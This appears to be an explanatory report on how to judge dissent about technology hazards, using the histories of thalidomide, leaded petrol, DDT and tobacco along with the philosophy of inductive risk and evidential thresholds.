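# What Counts as Inappropriate Dissent about Technology Hazards

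## Dissent about hazards and the two ways of being wrong

Dissent about a technology hazard is an objection to what most experts, or some official body, have concluded about whether a product or practice is dangerous. Much of it is useful because it exposes weak evidence, and sometimes the objector is right. Philosophers of science call objections that hinder knowledge inappropriate dissent, and their standard example is the tobacco industry's decades of denial that smoking causes lung cancer. People have argued over which objections are inappropriate since makers of leaded petrol defended their product in the 1920s. In today's debate over artificial intelligence (AI), those who warn of danger and those who doubt the warnings accuse each other of inappropriate dissent.

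While a dispute is still open, it can be very hard to tell appropriate dissent from inappropriate dissent. In the American review of the drug thalidomide, for example, the same objection brought its author both criticism and praise within about two years.

### The thalidomide file

In September 1960 the drug firm Merrell applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill that doctors abroad also prescribed for morning sickness. The drug was already available in dozens of countries, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, a short biography of the official who reviewed the application. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that West Germans alone were taking a million doses a day. Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, had joined the agency that August. In recollections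 published by the FDA, she says her supervisors gave her the file because she was new and they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill.

The application contained about thirty doctors' reports, many of which looked to Kelsey more like testimonials than studies. The agency's pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so it might have seemed safe in animal tests only because little of it entered their bodies. Early in 1961, Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for some time. She wrote to Merrell in May that the "burden of proof" on safety lay with the applicant, and that the firm had apparently known about the nerve damage without openly disclosing it. Merrell's contact man, Joseph Murray, telephoned her superior, called her letter "somewhat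 libelous" and asked whether it could be reconsidered, but her superior stood by her.

The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. She reasoned that if some months of the pills could injure an adult, up to nine months might injure a fetus, which cannot break drugs down as an adult can. Merrell had only a study of use late in pregnancy and offered a warning label instead of a new study. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug. According to UChicago Medicine, the drug caused missing or malformed limbs in roughly 8,000 infants worldwide, including 17 in the United States.

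After that it was easy to call her conduct courageous, and in 2010 the FDA made Kelsey the first recipient of an award named after her, for "Excellence and Courage in Protecting Public Health". Before the news from Germany, people had used other words. In the July 1962 Washington Post article that broke the story, reprinted in *Morton Mintz, NF ’64*, Mintz wrote that she had lived with insinuations that she was a "bureaucratic nitpicker". Kelsey recalled that the outside experts whom drug firms brought to meetings tended to think the agency was "obstructionist".

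Kelsey had not predicted the birth defects that seemed to prove her right. She admits she was very surprised by the news, and says her objections had rested "on theoretical grounds", because nobody had shown the drug to be safe. If thalidomide had been harmless, she could have written the same letters to Merrell, and the label "nitpicker" would probably have stuck. Her objection should be judged by whether evidence of safety existed in 1961, and it did not. Kelsey, who was a party to Merrell's own conference that September, says that when someone there asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, the invited experts stopped criticising the FDA because they realised that the data were missing. Murray answered that so many people had used the drug that any problem would have shown up. That argument has some merit, but it works only if somebody connects the injuries with the drug, and doctors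 who had noticed more malformed births had not yet done so.

### Why tolerate dissent that is false?

*Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner 2015) defines dissent as objecting to a particular conclusion, especially a widely held one. This report also uses the word for objections to a conclusion that an official body has adopted. A dissenter need not be an outsider, sincere, or correct.

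The classic case for tolerating all such dissent comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that an opinion people want to silence may be true, and that anyone who forbids it claims to be infallible. Or it may be mostly false but contain some truth that the accepted view lacks. He thinks even entirely false opinions are useful, because people who never have to defend a belief forget the reasons for it and eventually lose hold of what it means, leaving a "dead dogma". He also thinks people need to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, not just from their own teachers, because only believers will put the arguments as strongly as possible.

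Mill did not want every controversy to go on forever. He exempts geometry, where all the argument is on one side, and he expects the number of undisputed truths to grow as knowledge improves. He also accepts that governments have to act on opinions that might be wrong, and says they may do so as long as they leave everyone free to contradict them. Mill sees a great difference between presuming an opinion true because it has survived every attempt to refute it and presuming it true to prevent the attempt. By that standard, the FDA did Merrell no wrong, because it went on reading whatever the firm sent in while keeping the drug off the market.

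Boaz Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021), cites two cases from recent decades in which scientific dissenters prevailed. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren held that a bacterium causes peptic ulcers, sores of the stomach and upper gut that most doctors attributed to acid and stress. Dan Shechtman reported a quasicrystal, a solid whose atoms form an orderly pattern that never exactly repeats, when crystallographers considered repetition part of what a crystal is. Both views are now standard. These cases show that experts can agree and still be wrong about something they study every day, but not how often dissenters are right, since nobody keeps a comparable list of those who were wrong.

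Mill's argument has a gap when applied to hazards. The benefits he describes go to people who hear the debate and understand their own beliefs better as a result. But if officials wait for the debate to end before acting, the people breathing the fumes or taking the pills bear any harm from the delay. Mill's answer is to act now and keep arguing, which works well unless someone objects in order to prevent action.

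### Two errors and one solvent

Suppose a chemical firm introduces a new solvent for cleaning metal parts, and we want to know whether its vapour damages the livers of workers who breathe it. We could mistakenly judge the solvent hazardous, which is a false alarm (or false positive), or mistakenly judge it safe, which is a missed hazard (or false negative). Inductive risk is the risk of harm from such mistakes, whether from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

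The two mistakes tend to hurt different people. A false alarm costs the firm its sales and what it spent on development, which is called producer risk. When the mistake is a missed hazard, the workers get liver disease, and this is public risk. Earlier writers called it consumer risk, but Biddle and Leuschner prefer "public" because a product can harm people who never bought or used it.

The division is rough, because a false alarm also hurts the workers if the new solvent would have replaced a more harmful one. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* similarly argues that the drug law Congress passed in 1962, after thalidomide, led to fewer good drugs and so caused more deaths than the original tragedy. This criticism is of the 1962 law, whereas Kelsey had turned Merrell down under an earlier one. Still, patients can suffer from excessive caution, and they are hard to count because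 nobody can identify the person whom an undeveloped drug would have saved. People have argued in earnest since the 1950s about how to weigh one kind of loss against the other.

The evidential threshold is how strong the evidence must be before anyone accepts a claim or acts on it. Suppose researchers compare workers exposed to a solvent with unexposed workers and find more liver damage among the exposed. They then calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large if the solvent had no effect. By convention, they call the result significant if that probability is below 5 per cent. If it is 6 per cent, they have not shown harm by that standard, but the same data would show harm under a 7 per cent threshold.

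Moving the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely. The table gives an example in which a solvent's true effect is twice the study's standard error (its typical chance error) and the test looks only for harm.

| Threshold | Chance of a false alarm if the solvent is harmless | Chance of missing the hazard if it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 36% |
| 7% | 7% | 30% |
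| 45% | 45% | 3% |

Strict thresholds protect the firm and lax ones protect the workers, but none in the table protects both. A larger study would. With four times as many workers, the chance of missing the hazard at the 5 per cent threshold falls from 36 per cent to about 1 per cent. Miller argues that the convention is arbitrary only within limits. Scientists could just as well have chosen 6 per cent or 4.6 per cent, but at 45 per cent they would be reporting results hardly better than chance as findings.

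Researchers can also shift the balance between false alarms and missed hazards without changing the significance level, so a reader who checks only that level won't notice. Biddle and Leuschner take the example of bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles the hormone oestrogen, from earlier work. Ninety per cent of government-funded studies of low doses found a link with harmful effects, but none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen, which makes a false alarm less likely and a missed hazard much more likely.

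The threshold is how much evidence is enough, while the burden of proof determines who has to produce it and therefore who loses when there is none. If nobody has studied the new solvent, it goes on sale if the burden lies on those who allege harm, but stays in the warehouse if the burden lies on the firm. As Miller points out, the ordinary 5 per cent test already leans towards putting the burden on those who allege harm, since under that test a substance counts as safe until someone shows otherwise.

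American drug law shifted the burden of proof in steps. In 1937 the Massengill company dissolved a medicine in diethylene glycol, a solvent now familiar from antifreeze, without testing whether the mixture was poisonous. It killed 107 people. According to UChicago Medicine, the only offence authorities could find was that Massengill had called the product an elixir, a name reserved for solutions in alcohol. After these deaths, a 1938 law made firms submit an application before selling a new drug, but approval was automatic if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. Kelsey remembered a reminder that came on the fifty-ninth day, in case someone had overlooked the application. Only after the 1962 law did firms have to wait for the agency's consent. Her letter of May 1961 was thus mostly a claim about the burden of proof, and she neither needed nor tried to show that thalidomide was dangerous.

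### Three questions that people run together

Someone who calls an objection illegitimate may be claiming that the objector is wrong, that the objection damages inquiry, or that somebody is entitled to do something about it, and each of these claims needs its own argument.

A dissenter can be wrong without doing harm. Biddle and Leuschner imagine a person who disputes, with shoddy work, Einstein's finding that whether two events happen at the same time depends on how the observer is moving. This would be bad science, but it wouldn't disrupt physicists' work, because nobody with money or power has any use for the objection. In their view, climate science is different. Scientists have to keep answering the same poor objections, and some may grow afraid to state a conclusion as firmly as the evidence allows. Biddle and Leuschner also grant that low-quality research can do some good by provoking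 discussion, so the harm depends on what happens after an objection is made. Several philosophers have since tried to turn this idea into formal conditions.

Being right does not make a contribution useful either. If the solvent firm tests its product on rats that could not have shown the damage, its conclusion that the solvent is harmless may be true, but the test provides no evidence for it.

Misleading information can also harm inquiry. Kelsey tells of an investigator, H. Weicker, who suspected thalidomide and wrote to American medical centres to ask whether they too were seeing more deformed babies. Only one, in Cincinnati, had cases. Weicker believed that the drug was on sale across the United States, concluded that it could not be the cause, and discounted the Cincinnati babies. The drug had never gone on general sale in the United States, but Merrell, which was based in Cincinnati,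 had given it to doctors for trials. The near-absence of American cases was therefore what one would expect if thalidomide was to blame. Kelsey says that a letter from the German manufacturer gave the impression that Americans could buy the drug, and she doubted that the company was confused.

A further question is what anyone may do about inappropriate dissent. Some philosophers use the term "targeting" for acting against dissent or dissenters, which can mean anything from publishing who pays them to refusing them a hearing. Mill thought the law should play no part in this. He considered suppressing facts and misrepresenting opponents the worst offences in argument, but he thought people commit them in good faith so often that a court could rarely prove guilt. He did allow the public to condemn a lack of candour, provided they judged it by a person's conduct and not by the side the person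 took. Miller offers a test for inappropriate dissent but agrees with his critics that targeting may be unwise even when the test is met. Murray skipped the earlier questions when he telephoned Kelsey's superior to ask whether her letter could be reconsidered, although he could have sent her the missing evidence instead.

### Who counts as the dissenter

So far Kelsey has been the dissenter, because doctors in dozens of countries were prescribing the drug she would not approve. But her refusals were also the official position of the US government, and Merrell was dissenting from that position. Kelsey recalls that after reports of birth defects came in from Europe, the company called the link a false association and insisted that the drug could not possibly be responsible. Over the following months, this became the minority view. Anyone who held the same opinion about thalidomide from 1960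 to 1962 would have gone from conformist to dissenter, or the reverse.

Either the person who warns or the person who reassures can be the dissenter, depending on whose conclusion is taken as the accepted one, and for a new product there may be hardly any accepted conclusion. In the solvent example, if the firm's own toxicologists publish first and the trade journals repeat their findings, a factory doctor with a dozen sick patients will seem to be attacking established knowledge. If a health agency lists the vapour as toxic first, the toxicologists will seem to be attacking it, even if they bring the same data. The makers of a product usually study it before anyone else does, so they have a good chance of publishing first.

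## 1920s to 1970s: lead, pesticide and tobacco firms decide what counts as proof

The makers of leaded petrol had this head start. In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that adding about 3 cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, to a gallon of petrol stopped engines from "knocking" (burning their fuel too abruptly under load). Car makers could then build engines that compressed the fuel harder and got more work out of it. Nriagu recounts in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (1998) that the fuel went on sale early in 1923 and that workers at the plants that made the additive soon began to die.

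### Leaded petrol and the Kehoe rule

The makers suspended sales on 5 May 1925. On 20 May the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought manufacturers, doctors, health officials and trade unionists together in Washington. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records the discussion. Cumming said at the start that no federal law would let him restrict the product even if it proved harmful. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, put the deaths at between 11 and 15 and said the men had died insane. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau counted 149 poisonings among the cases company speakers had mentioned that day.

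Everyone agreed that the concentrated lead additive could kill, but they disagreed about whether exhaust from cars burning it in diluted form was dangerous. There was hardly any accepted conclusion about the exhaust to dissent from. New York City had banned the fuel. People had taken a statement from the federal Bureau of Mines as final, but the Secretary of the Interior now said the bureau had meant it as a progress report.

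Robert Kehoe, a young Cincinnati doctor whom General Motors had hired the year before to investigate the factory poisonings, answered for the industry. He promised that distribution would stop immediately if anyone could show an "actual hazard" to the public, but he said nobody should discard a product so useful for saving fuel "on the basis of opinions". Alan Loeb, whose research Nriagu draws on, later named this the Kehoe rule: lead is acceptable until somebody shows harm. Joseph Aub of Harvard, who studied lead poisoning, thought that with exposure so wide, somebody should first prove that the lead was not poisonous. He calculated that treating all American petrol would scatter 50,000 tons of lead over the country each year.

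The critics could not cite any poisoned pedestrians, but Henderson had estimated how much lead people would inhale on the street. Burning leaded petrol gives off carbon monoxide and lead in a roughly known ratio, so he could estimate the lead from carbon monoxide measurements he and a colleague had already made in city streets. He calculated that a man breathing street air for ten hours would inhale about half a milligram of lead. According to a published estimate, 1 milligram a day would almost certainly poison someone. His figure assumed that all the lead left the car, and he admitted that some stuck in the muffler.

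Alice Hamilton, who taught industrial medicine at Harvard, said she knew of no lead trade that anyone had made entirely safe, even with medical supervision and a conscientious employer, and she asked how anyone could supervise a whole country. Lead builds up slowly in the body and rarely causes striking symptoms. Henderson thought 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would miss a mild case. Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the additive, claimed a "100 per cent record" for the fuel in use. But a clean record was weak evidence of safety if doctors could not recognise the illness. Joseph Murray of Merrell made the same mistake about thalidomide in 1961.

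Kehoe's own experiments gave reason to doubt his comparison groups. He had applied leaded petrol to the skin of guinea pigs, and when he killed some for analysis, the untreated animals contained practically as much lead as the treated ones. Dust from returned cans of the concentrate, which were stored in the same large room, had apparently reached all the animals, and Kehoe conceded that this had spoiled the measurement. Similarly, he found that exposed people excreted no more lead than men from Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had sold the fuel, and he concluded that such amounts were of no particular importance. Aub replied that normal people excrete no lead at all. If the comparison group is also contaminated, a real hazard can go undetected even when the experimenter is honest.

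The industry's speakers dismissed the critics mainly for lacking proof, and partly for being frightened. Howard, who called the additive an "apparent gift of God", wanted decisions to rest on "not fears but facts". Kehoe said newspaper "hysteria" had made men imagine they had lead poisoning, and described one who really had trench mouth, a gum infection. No doubt there were such men, but they had no bearing on Henderson's calculation. Henderson also had letters showing that in 1922 the company had asked him to investigate the danger. He had agreed on condition that he could work freely, and the company had dropped the matter. The company was therefore partly responsible for any lack of facts among its critics in 1925.

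Hamilton asked the chemists to find a different anti-knock agent. *Ethyl lead gas history* treats the executives' claim that there was no alternative as false. Charles Kettering, the Ethyl corporation's own president, had told the conference that morning that engines could run on alcohols at high compression without knocking, though they could not do so on the ordinary petrol that made up most of the supply unless it was treated.

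The conference asked for a committee of seven experts. One official wanted sales to continue while the committee worked, because otherwise there would be no exposed people to examine, but the health commissioner who had proposed the committee refused. In January 1926 the members sent Cumming the *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities* (Howell, Chesney and colleagues 1926). They saw "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel if proper regulations controlled its sale and use. But they also cautioned that widespread use might create dangers they had been unable to study, that even slight storage of lead might eventually cause chronic disease, and that the investigation must continue. One member, David Edsall of Harvard, had been among those warning of a hazard the previous May.

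The public investigation of leaded gasoline did lapse. According to Nriagu, the Public Health Service refused to fund more research and took Kehoe's advice to leave it to the industry, which built him a laboratory, paid almost all his salary and financed most of his studies. The Kehoe rule might have worked tolerably if someone independent had kept looking for the hazard, but the companies that would lose most by finding it controlled the search. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey, which owned the Ethyl corporation, gained from every year of delay. They would be vindicated if lead turned out to be harmless, and otherwise the public would bear the harm during the decades it took to prove it. By the early 1970s, American cars were emitting more than 270,000 tons of lead a year.

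### Clair Patterson asks what "normal" means

After 1926 anyone who thought leaded petrol was dangerous was dissenting from an official conclusion. The most effective dissenter was Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had used traces of lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth and had learned how easily modern lead contaminates a sample. According to Caltech, where he worked, his 1965 paper challenged the belief that nature and industry supplied roughly equal amounts of the lead people absorbed and that the total was safe. Patterson estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors, and wrote that the average resident was suffering "severe chronic lead insult". If he was right, the lead levels in Kehoe's unexposed men were typical but not natural or safe.

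Kehoe refereed Patterson's paper. He thought Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the field but advised the editor to print it so that others could refute it. But accounts of Patterson's career, which rely partly on his own recollections, say that the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute stopped funding him and that people close to the industry pressed Caltech to dismiss him. Caltech kept him. In 1971 the National Research Council left him off its panel on lead in the air, although hardly anyone could measure lead better.

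According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *50 years ago Building the case against lead*, his opponents could cite 40 years of scientific studies, all of which the industry had paid for. Later evidence contradicted them. The paediatrician Herbert Needleman found that long exposure to small amounts of lead could cause lasting neurological damage in children who showed no obvious signs of poisoning, according to PBS's *The Man Who Warned the World About Lead*. Hamilton had warned in 1925 that such harm would be hard to notice. Between 1976 and 1980, as American refiners used less lead, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third.

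### *Silent Spring*

Rachel Carson, a biologist and writer who had worked for the government's Fish and Wildlife Service, also dissented from official policy. When her book *Silent Spring* came out in 1962, the US Department of Agriculture was promoting DDT and related insecticides and had sprayed whole districts from the air. Carson argued that these compounds persist in soil and water, build up in predators, kill birds and fish, and may cause cancer in people. She did not ask for a general ban, and wrote, "It is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used."

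Many of Carson's opponents wrote about her instead of pesticide residues. She had a master's degree in zoology but no doctorate and no university post. William Darby, a nutrition scientist, contrasted her qualifications with those of the country's scientific leaders in *Chemical & Engineering News* and concluded that readers should ignore her book. The magazine headed his review "Silence, Miss Carson". The pesticide maker Velsicol warned her publisher about "sinister influences" that wanted to cut Western food production to Soviet-bloc levels. According to second-hand accounts, Ezra Taft Benson, a former Secretary of Agriculture, asked why a "spinster" with no children should care so much about genetics. Many reviewers called her emotional or hysterical in print.

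Some critics rightly objected that Carson said little about the people whom DDT had saved from malaria and typhus, which a reader deciding what to do about insecticides would need to know. But her degree is irrelevant to that objection, which is about how to weigh harms and benefits.

President Kennedy asked his Science Advisory Committee to investigate pesticides, and it published *Use of Pesticides* in May 1963. The advisers wrote that farmers and health officials had to keep using pesticides, but that too little was known about the effects of long exposure and that the country should aim to eliminate the persistent toxic ones. They credited Carson's book with alerting the public. They also objected to a rule that favored manufacturers. When the Department of Agriculture refused to register a pesticide, the firm could register it "under protest" and keep selling it while the government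 built a case. Firms could therefore gain sales from delay without having to win the scientific argument, until Congress abolished the rule in 1964.

Later evidence on wildlife supported Carson. In 1967 the British biologist Derek Ratcliffe reported that the eggshells of peregrines and other birds of prey had become thinner since the late 1940s, when DDT came into wide use. Later experiments showed that a breakdown product of DDT could cause this thinning. The US Environmental Protection Agency cancelled most uses of DDT in 1972. The evidence that DDT causes cancer in people is still weaker than the evidence that it harms birds, so Carson's critics were entitled to challenge her on that point.

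### Tobacco and the uses of controversy

The first warnings about cigarettes came from scientists outside the industry, and the tobacco firms became the dissenters as evidence accumulated. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared hospital patients who had lung cancer with patients who did not. Each group included 649 men. Two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the men without it. In 1953 Ernst Wynder and his colleagues produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on the animals' skin.

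That December the heads of nearly all the large American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Accounts date the meeting to either the 14th or the 15th because, according to Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*, the executives met among themselves on the first day and with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton on the second. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quotes a Hill & Knowlton memo of 15 December describing the planned campaign as "entirely 'pro-cigarettes'". Under the plan, the agency would hire all the staff and disburse all the money. The meeting led to the creation of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which Hill & Knowlton ran (Tobacco Tactics, *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*).

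On 4 January 1954 the companies announced the committee in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They accepted people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for research. They also said that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities disagreed about which was responsible, and that nobody had proved cigarettes were a cause. Like Kehoe, they promised to act responsibly but left others to prove the harm.

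In the 1950s the dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer was still partly scientific. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a pipe smoker who advised the British tobacco manufacturers for a fee, suggested that some inherited trait might make people both want to smoke and develop cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that if smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers and an inherited trait explains the whole difference, the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found such a trait. In 1964 an advisory committee to the Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and from then on the companies were contradicting an official finding.

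Tobacco firms kept contradicting the evidence on smoking, and the writer of a 1969 document from the files of Brown & Williamson, the maker of Kool cigarettes, explained why. "Doubt is our product", the writer said, because it was the best way to compete with the facts about smoking that the public already had in mind. The document names no author, and secondary accounts disagree about who wrote it, some crediting an executive and others an unknown author. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* gives its archive number, and the adjacent pages in the file include the order for the project from John Burgard, the company's executive vice president for sales and public relations. SourceWatch suggests that a marketing supervisor, Robert Pittman, wrote it, but calls this an educated guess.

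People usually quote the sentence about doubt but leave out what follows, where the writer says that a public controversy would give the company a chance to "put across the real facts about smoking and health". He may have believed that the facts were on his side, or he may have been writing what his superiors wanted to read. Either way, he wanted a controversy to influence public opinion. Writers now call this manufactured doubt, meaning research or publicity intended to make a well-supported finding look uncertain. A neighbouring paper on the campaign's objectives attributes the case against cigarettes to "publicity-seeking opportunists". The company went as far as showing focus groups Kool advertisements with text about smoking and disease.

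### What company archives can prove

Outsiders know all this because the companies' internal files became public. In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco. *The Cigarette Papers* (Glantz, Bero and colleagues) analyses them. Lawsuits later forced the industry to release millions more. Such papers are good evidence of what particular people intended. In a 1972 memo that SourceWatch reproduces, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, a lobby group, described the industry's strategy over nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

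The files are also good evidence of who paid for research, who chose it and what the firms knew. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) uses them to examine industry lawyers' role in selecting scientific projects. Philip Morris publicly maintained that smoking had not been proved harmful, but Kluger, a historian of the industry, cites a November 1961 memo in which the firm's research chief, Helmut Wakeham, reported that his staff had confirmed traces of 42 known carcinogens in cigarette smoke.

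But a memo about why a company paid for a study doesn't show whether the scientist who ran it was sincere. Fisher took the industry's money, yet his objection fit his long-held views on heredity and on inferring causes from correlations, and he may well have made it without being paid. Cornfield's group could answer the objection without deciding whether he was sincere. Views also differed within the companies. A research head at British American Tobacco, Brown & Williamson's parent company, wrote in 1976 that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay", according to ColdType (2017). The Spokesman-Review reports that British American Tobacco considered admitting in 1980 that smoking causes cancer.

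Tobacco companies' files also can't substitute for those of other industries. The European Environment Agency points out that most industries have never had to disclose theirs. Without such files, an outsider can often find out who paid for a study but can only guess what the payer hoped to achieve. We know who funded Kehoe, for instance, but we can't tell from that whether he believed what he said about lead.

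Opponents of the three warnings relied on these grounds:

| Warning | Credentials | Motive | Insufficient proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Kehoe considered Patterson ignorant of the field | Little used; Kehoe and Howard spoke of hysteria and fear | Nobody had shown that exhaust poisoned the public |
| Pesticides | Carson had no doctorate or university post | "Sinister influences"; a "spinster" with no reason to care about genetics | Harm to people from long exposure was unproven |
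| Cigarettes | Brown & Williamson's planners called critics' statements "unscientific" | "Publicity-seeking opportunists" | Statistics could not prove that smoking was a cause |

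## 1950s to 1990s: the argument over who should bear the cost of error

Defenders of leaded petrol, insecticides and cigarettes all demanded proof of harm but seldom said how much would be enough. The amount of proof required determines how often firms lose a safe product and how often the public is exposed to a dangerous one. From the 1950s philosophers argued about whether scientists should decide how much proof to require, and in 1980 the US Supreme Court considered the question of how much was needed.

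### Producer's risk and consumer's risk

The terms "producer's risk" and "consumer's risk" came from factory inspection. Testing every part in a shipment costs too much, so inspectors test a sample and then accept or return the whole lot. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked on quality control at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), they used probability theory to design a procedure to protect the buyer from bad lots with as little inspection as possible. The American Society for Quality credits Dodge and his Bell colleagues with developing both concepts.

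Suppose a buyer tests 50 switches from a large shipment and accepts the shipment if no more than one is faulty. If only 1 per cent of the shipment is faulty, the sample will still contain too many faulty switches about 9 per cent of the time, and the buyer will return the shipment. That is the producer's risk. If 8 per cent is faulty, the buyer will accept it about 8 per cent of the time, which is the consumer's risk. A buyer who allows up to two faulty switches in the sample cuts the producer's risk to about 1 per cent but raises the consumer's risk to about 23 per cent.

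According to NIST, the US standards institute, Dodge said in 1942 that his system made inspections stricter when more was at stake. This would not have been controversial in a factory, where the buyer and seller could agree on both risks in a contract and a bad switch could usually be replaced. But people who breathe a solvent at work have rarely negotiated an error rate with its manufacturer, and a damaged liver is much harder to replace than a switch.

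### Rudner's argument

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that all scientists are in much the same position as the inspector. Others had already argued that values affect science because scientists choose their topics and have biases. Rudner thought these arguments were weak because an opponent could reply that choosing a topic comes before the science and that bias is a defect scientists should try to remove.

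Rudner's own argument starts from the claim that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so the scientist has to decide when it is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. For example, we should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered that question.

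Suppose researchers compare 1,000 workers who use a solvent with 1,000 who don't, testing only for an increase in liver disease. Without the solvent, 1 per cent of workers get the disease. If the solvent is harmful, 2 per cent of its users get it. At the 5 per cent significance threshold, the researchers will report harm if the users have roughly nine more cases than the others. At 20 per cent, a difference of four or five cases is enough. If the solvent is harmful, they will miss the hazard about 42 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent threshold and about 16 per cent of the time at the 20 per cent threshold.

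Suppose that before the study the solvent is as likely to be harmful as harmless. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit and a missed hazard as a loss of 10, the expected loss from the 5 per cent test is ½ × 0.05 × 1 + ½ × 0.42 × 10, or about 2.1 units. The table gives the other results.

| | 5% threshold | 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm if the solvent is harmless | 5% | 20% |
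| Chance of missing the hazard if it is harmful | 42% | 16% |
| Expected cost if a missed hazard is ten times as bad | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected cost if a false alarm is ten times as bad | 0.46 | 1.08 |

The lenient threshold is better in the first case and the strict one in the second, although the data and the disease are the same. The strict threshold is better here only if a false alarm is more than about 1.75 times as bad as a missed hazard, so the lenient one is better even if the two mistakes are equally bad. A scientist who uses 5 per cent out of habit in a study of this size is therefore acting as if false alarms were worse, perhaps without having thought about it.

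But the threshold depends on how common hazards are as well as how bad each mistake is. If only one in twenty such solvents is harmful, the strict test then has a slightly lower expected loss (0.26 against 0.27), even when a missed hazard is ten times as bad as a false alarm. People with the same values can therefore disagree about the threshold because they have different estimates of how common hazards are.

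### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that scientists must make value judgments if they accept hypotheses. He concluded that they shouldn't accept hypotheses at all, but should say how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do.

His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor about to vaccinate a child needs to be very sure that it doesn't, but a vet treating a pet monkey may accept less certainty. If a scientist announces that the vaccine is safe, the announcement can't suit both of them. Using the stricter standard for everybody doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkey. The problem is worse for a scientific law, since people will rely on it in countless decisions that nobody has thought of yet. If the scientist instead reports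 the probability that the vaccine is safe, both the doctor and the vet can use it.

The same approach works for the solvent. Someone who thinks a missed hazard is ten times as bad as a false alarm should restrict the solvent once the probability of harm passes 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Someone who thinks a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed hazard should wait until it passes 10 in 11, or about 91 per cent. Scientists who report a 30 per cent probability of harm haven't taken sides, although the first person will restrict the solvent and the second won't.

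Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 30 per cent is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 30 per cent, which also requires deciding that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, for the same reasons. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain what a scientist is doing when she writes "30 per cent" in a report. Jeffrey counted the objection among the weightiest against his view. He also admitted that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability on a hypothesis, and that physics books list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability. He thought such difficulties might defeat his own account but could not save Rudner's.

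Jeffrey was right that one verdict can't suit every decision, and publishing a probability is usually better than publishing "safe" or "unsafe". But scientists may not be able to reach that probability without making the judgments he wanted to leave to others.

### Douglas and the rat livers

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argues that scientists often can't leave it to officials to weigh the consequences of error. She points out that people treat what scientists say as authoritative, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable harm their errors cause. She also shows that scientists risk harmful mistakes long before they have a conclusion to report, at stages that officials never see.

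Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats various doses of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then examined slides of the rats' organs. Regulators relied heavily on the findings from the female rats' livers. Three sets of experts counted the tumours on the same slides and got different results. Dow's scientists made the first count, and Robert Squire made another for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980. In 1990 the paper industry had seven pathologists re-examine the slides, using newer rules for classifying liver damage. They still disagreed, so they voted on the slides and called it a consensus if four of the seven agreed. The new count led the state of Maine to relax its dioxin rules.

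A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will raise few false alarms but may miss some cancers, and one who calls them all malignant will do the opposite. Douglas supports hiding from the pathologists which rats got which dose, but this precaution could only partly work here because the two higher doses had visibly poisoned the livers. An expert could tell which slides came from those rats, and most of the doubtful growths were on those slides.

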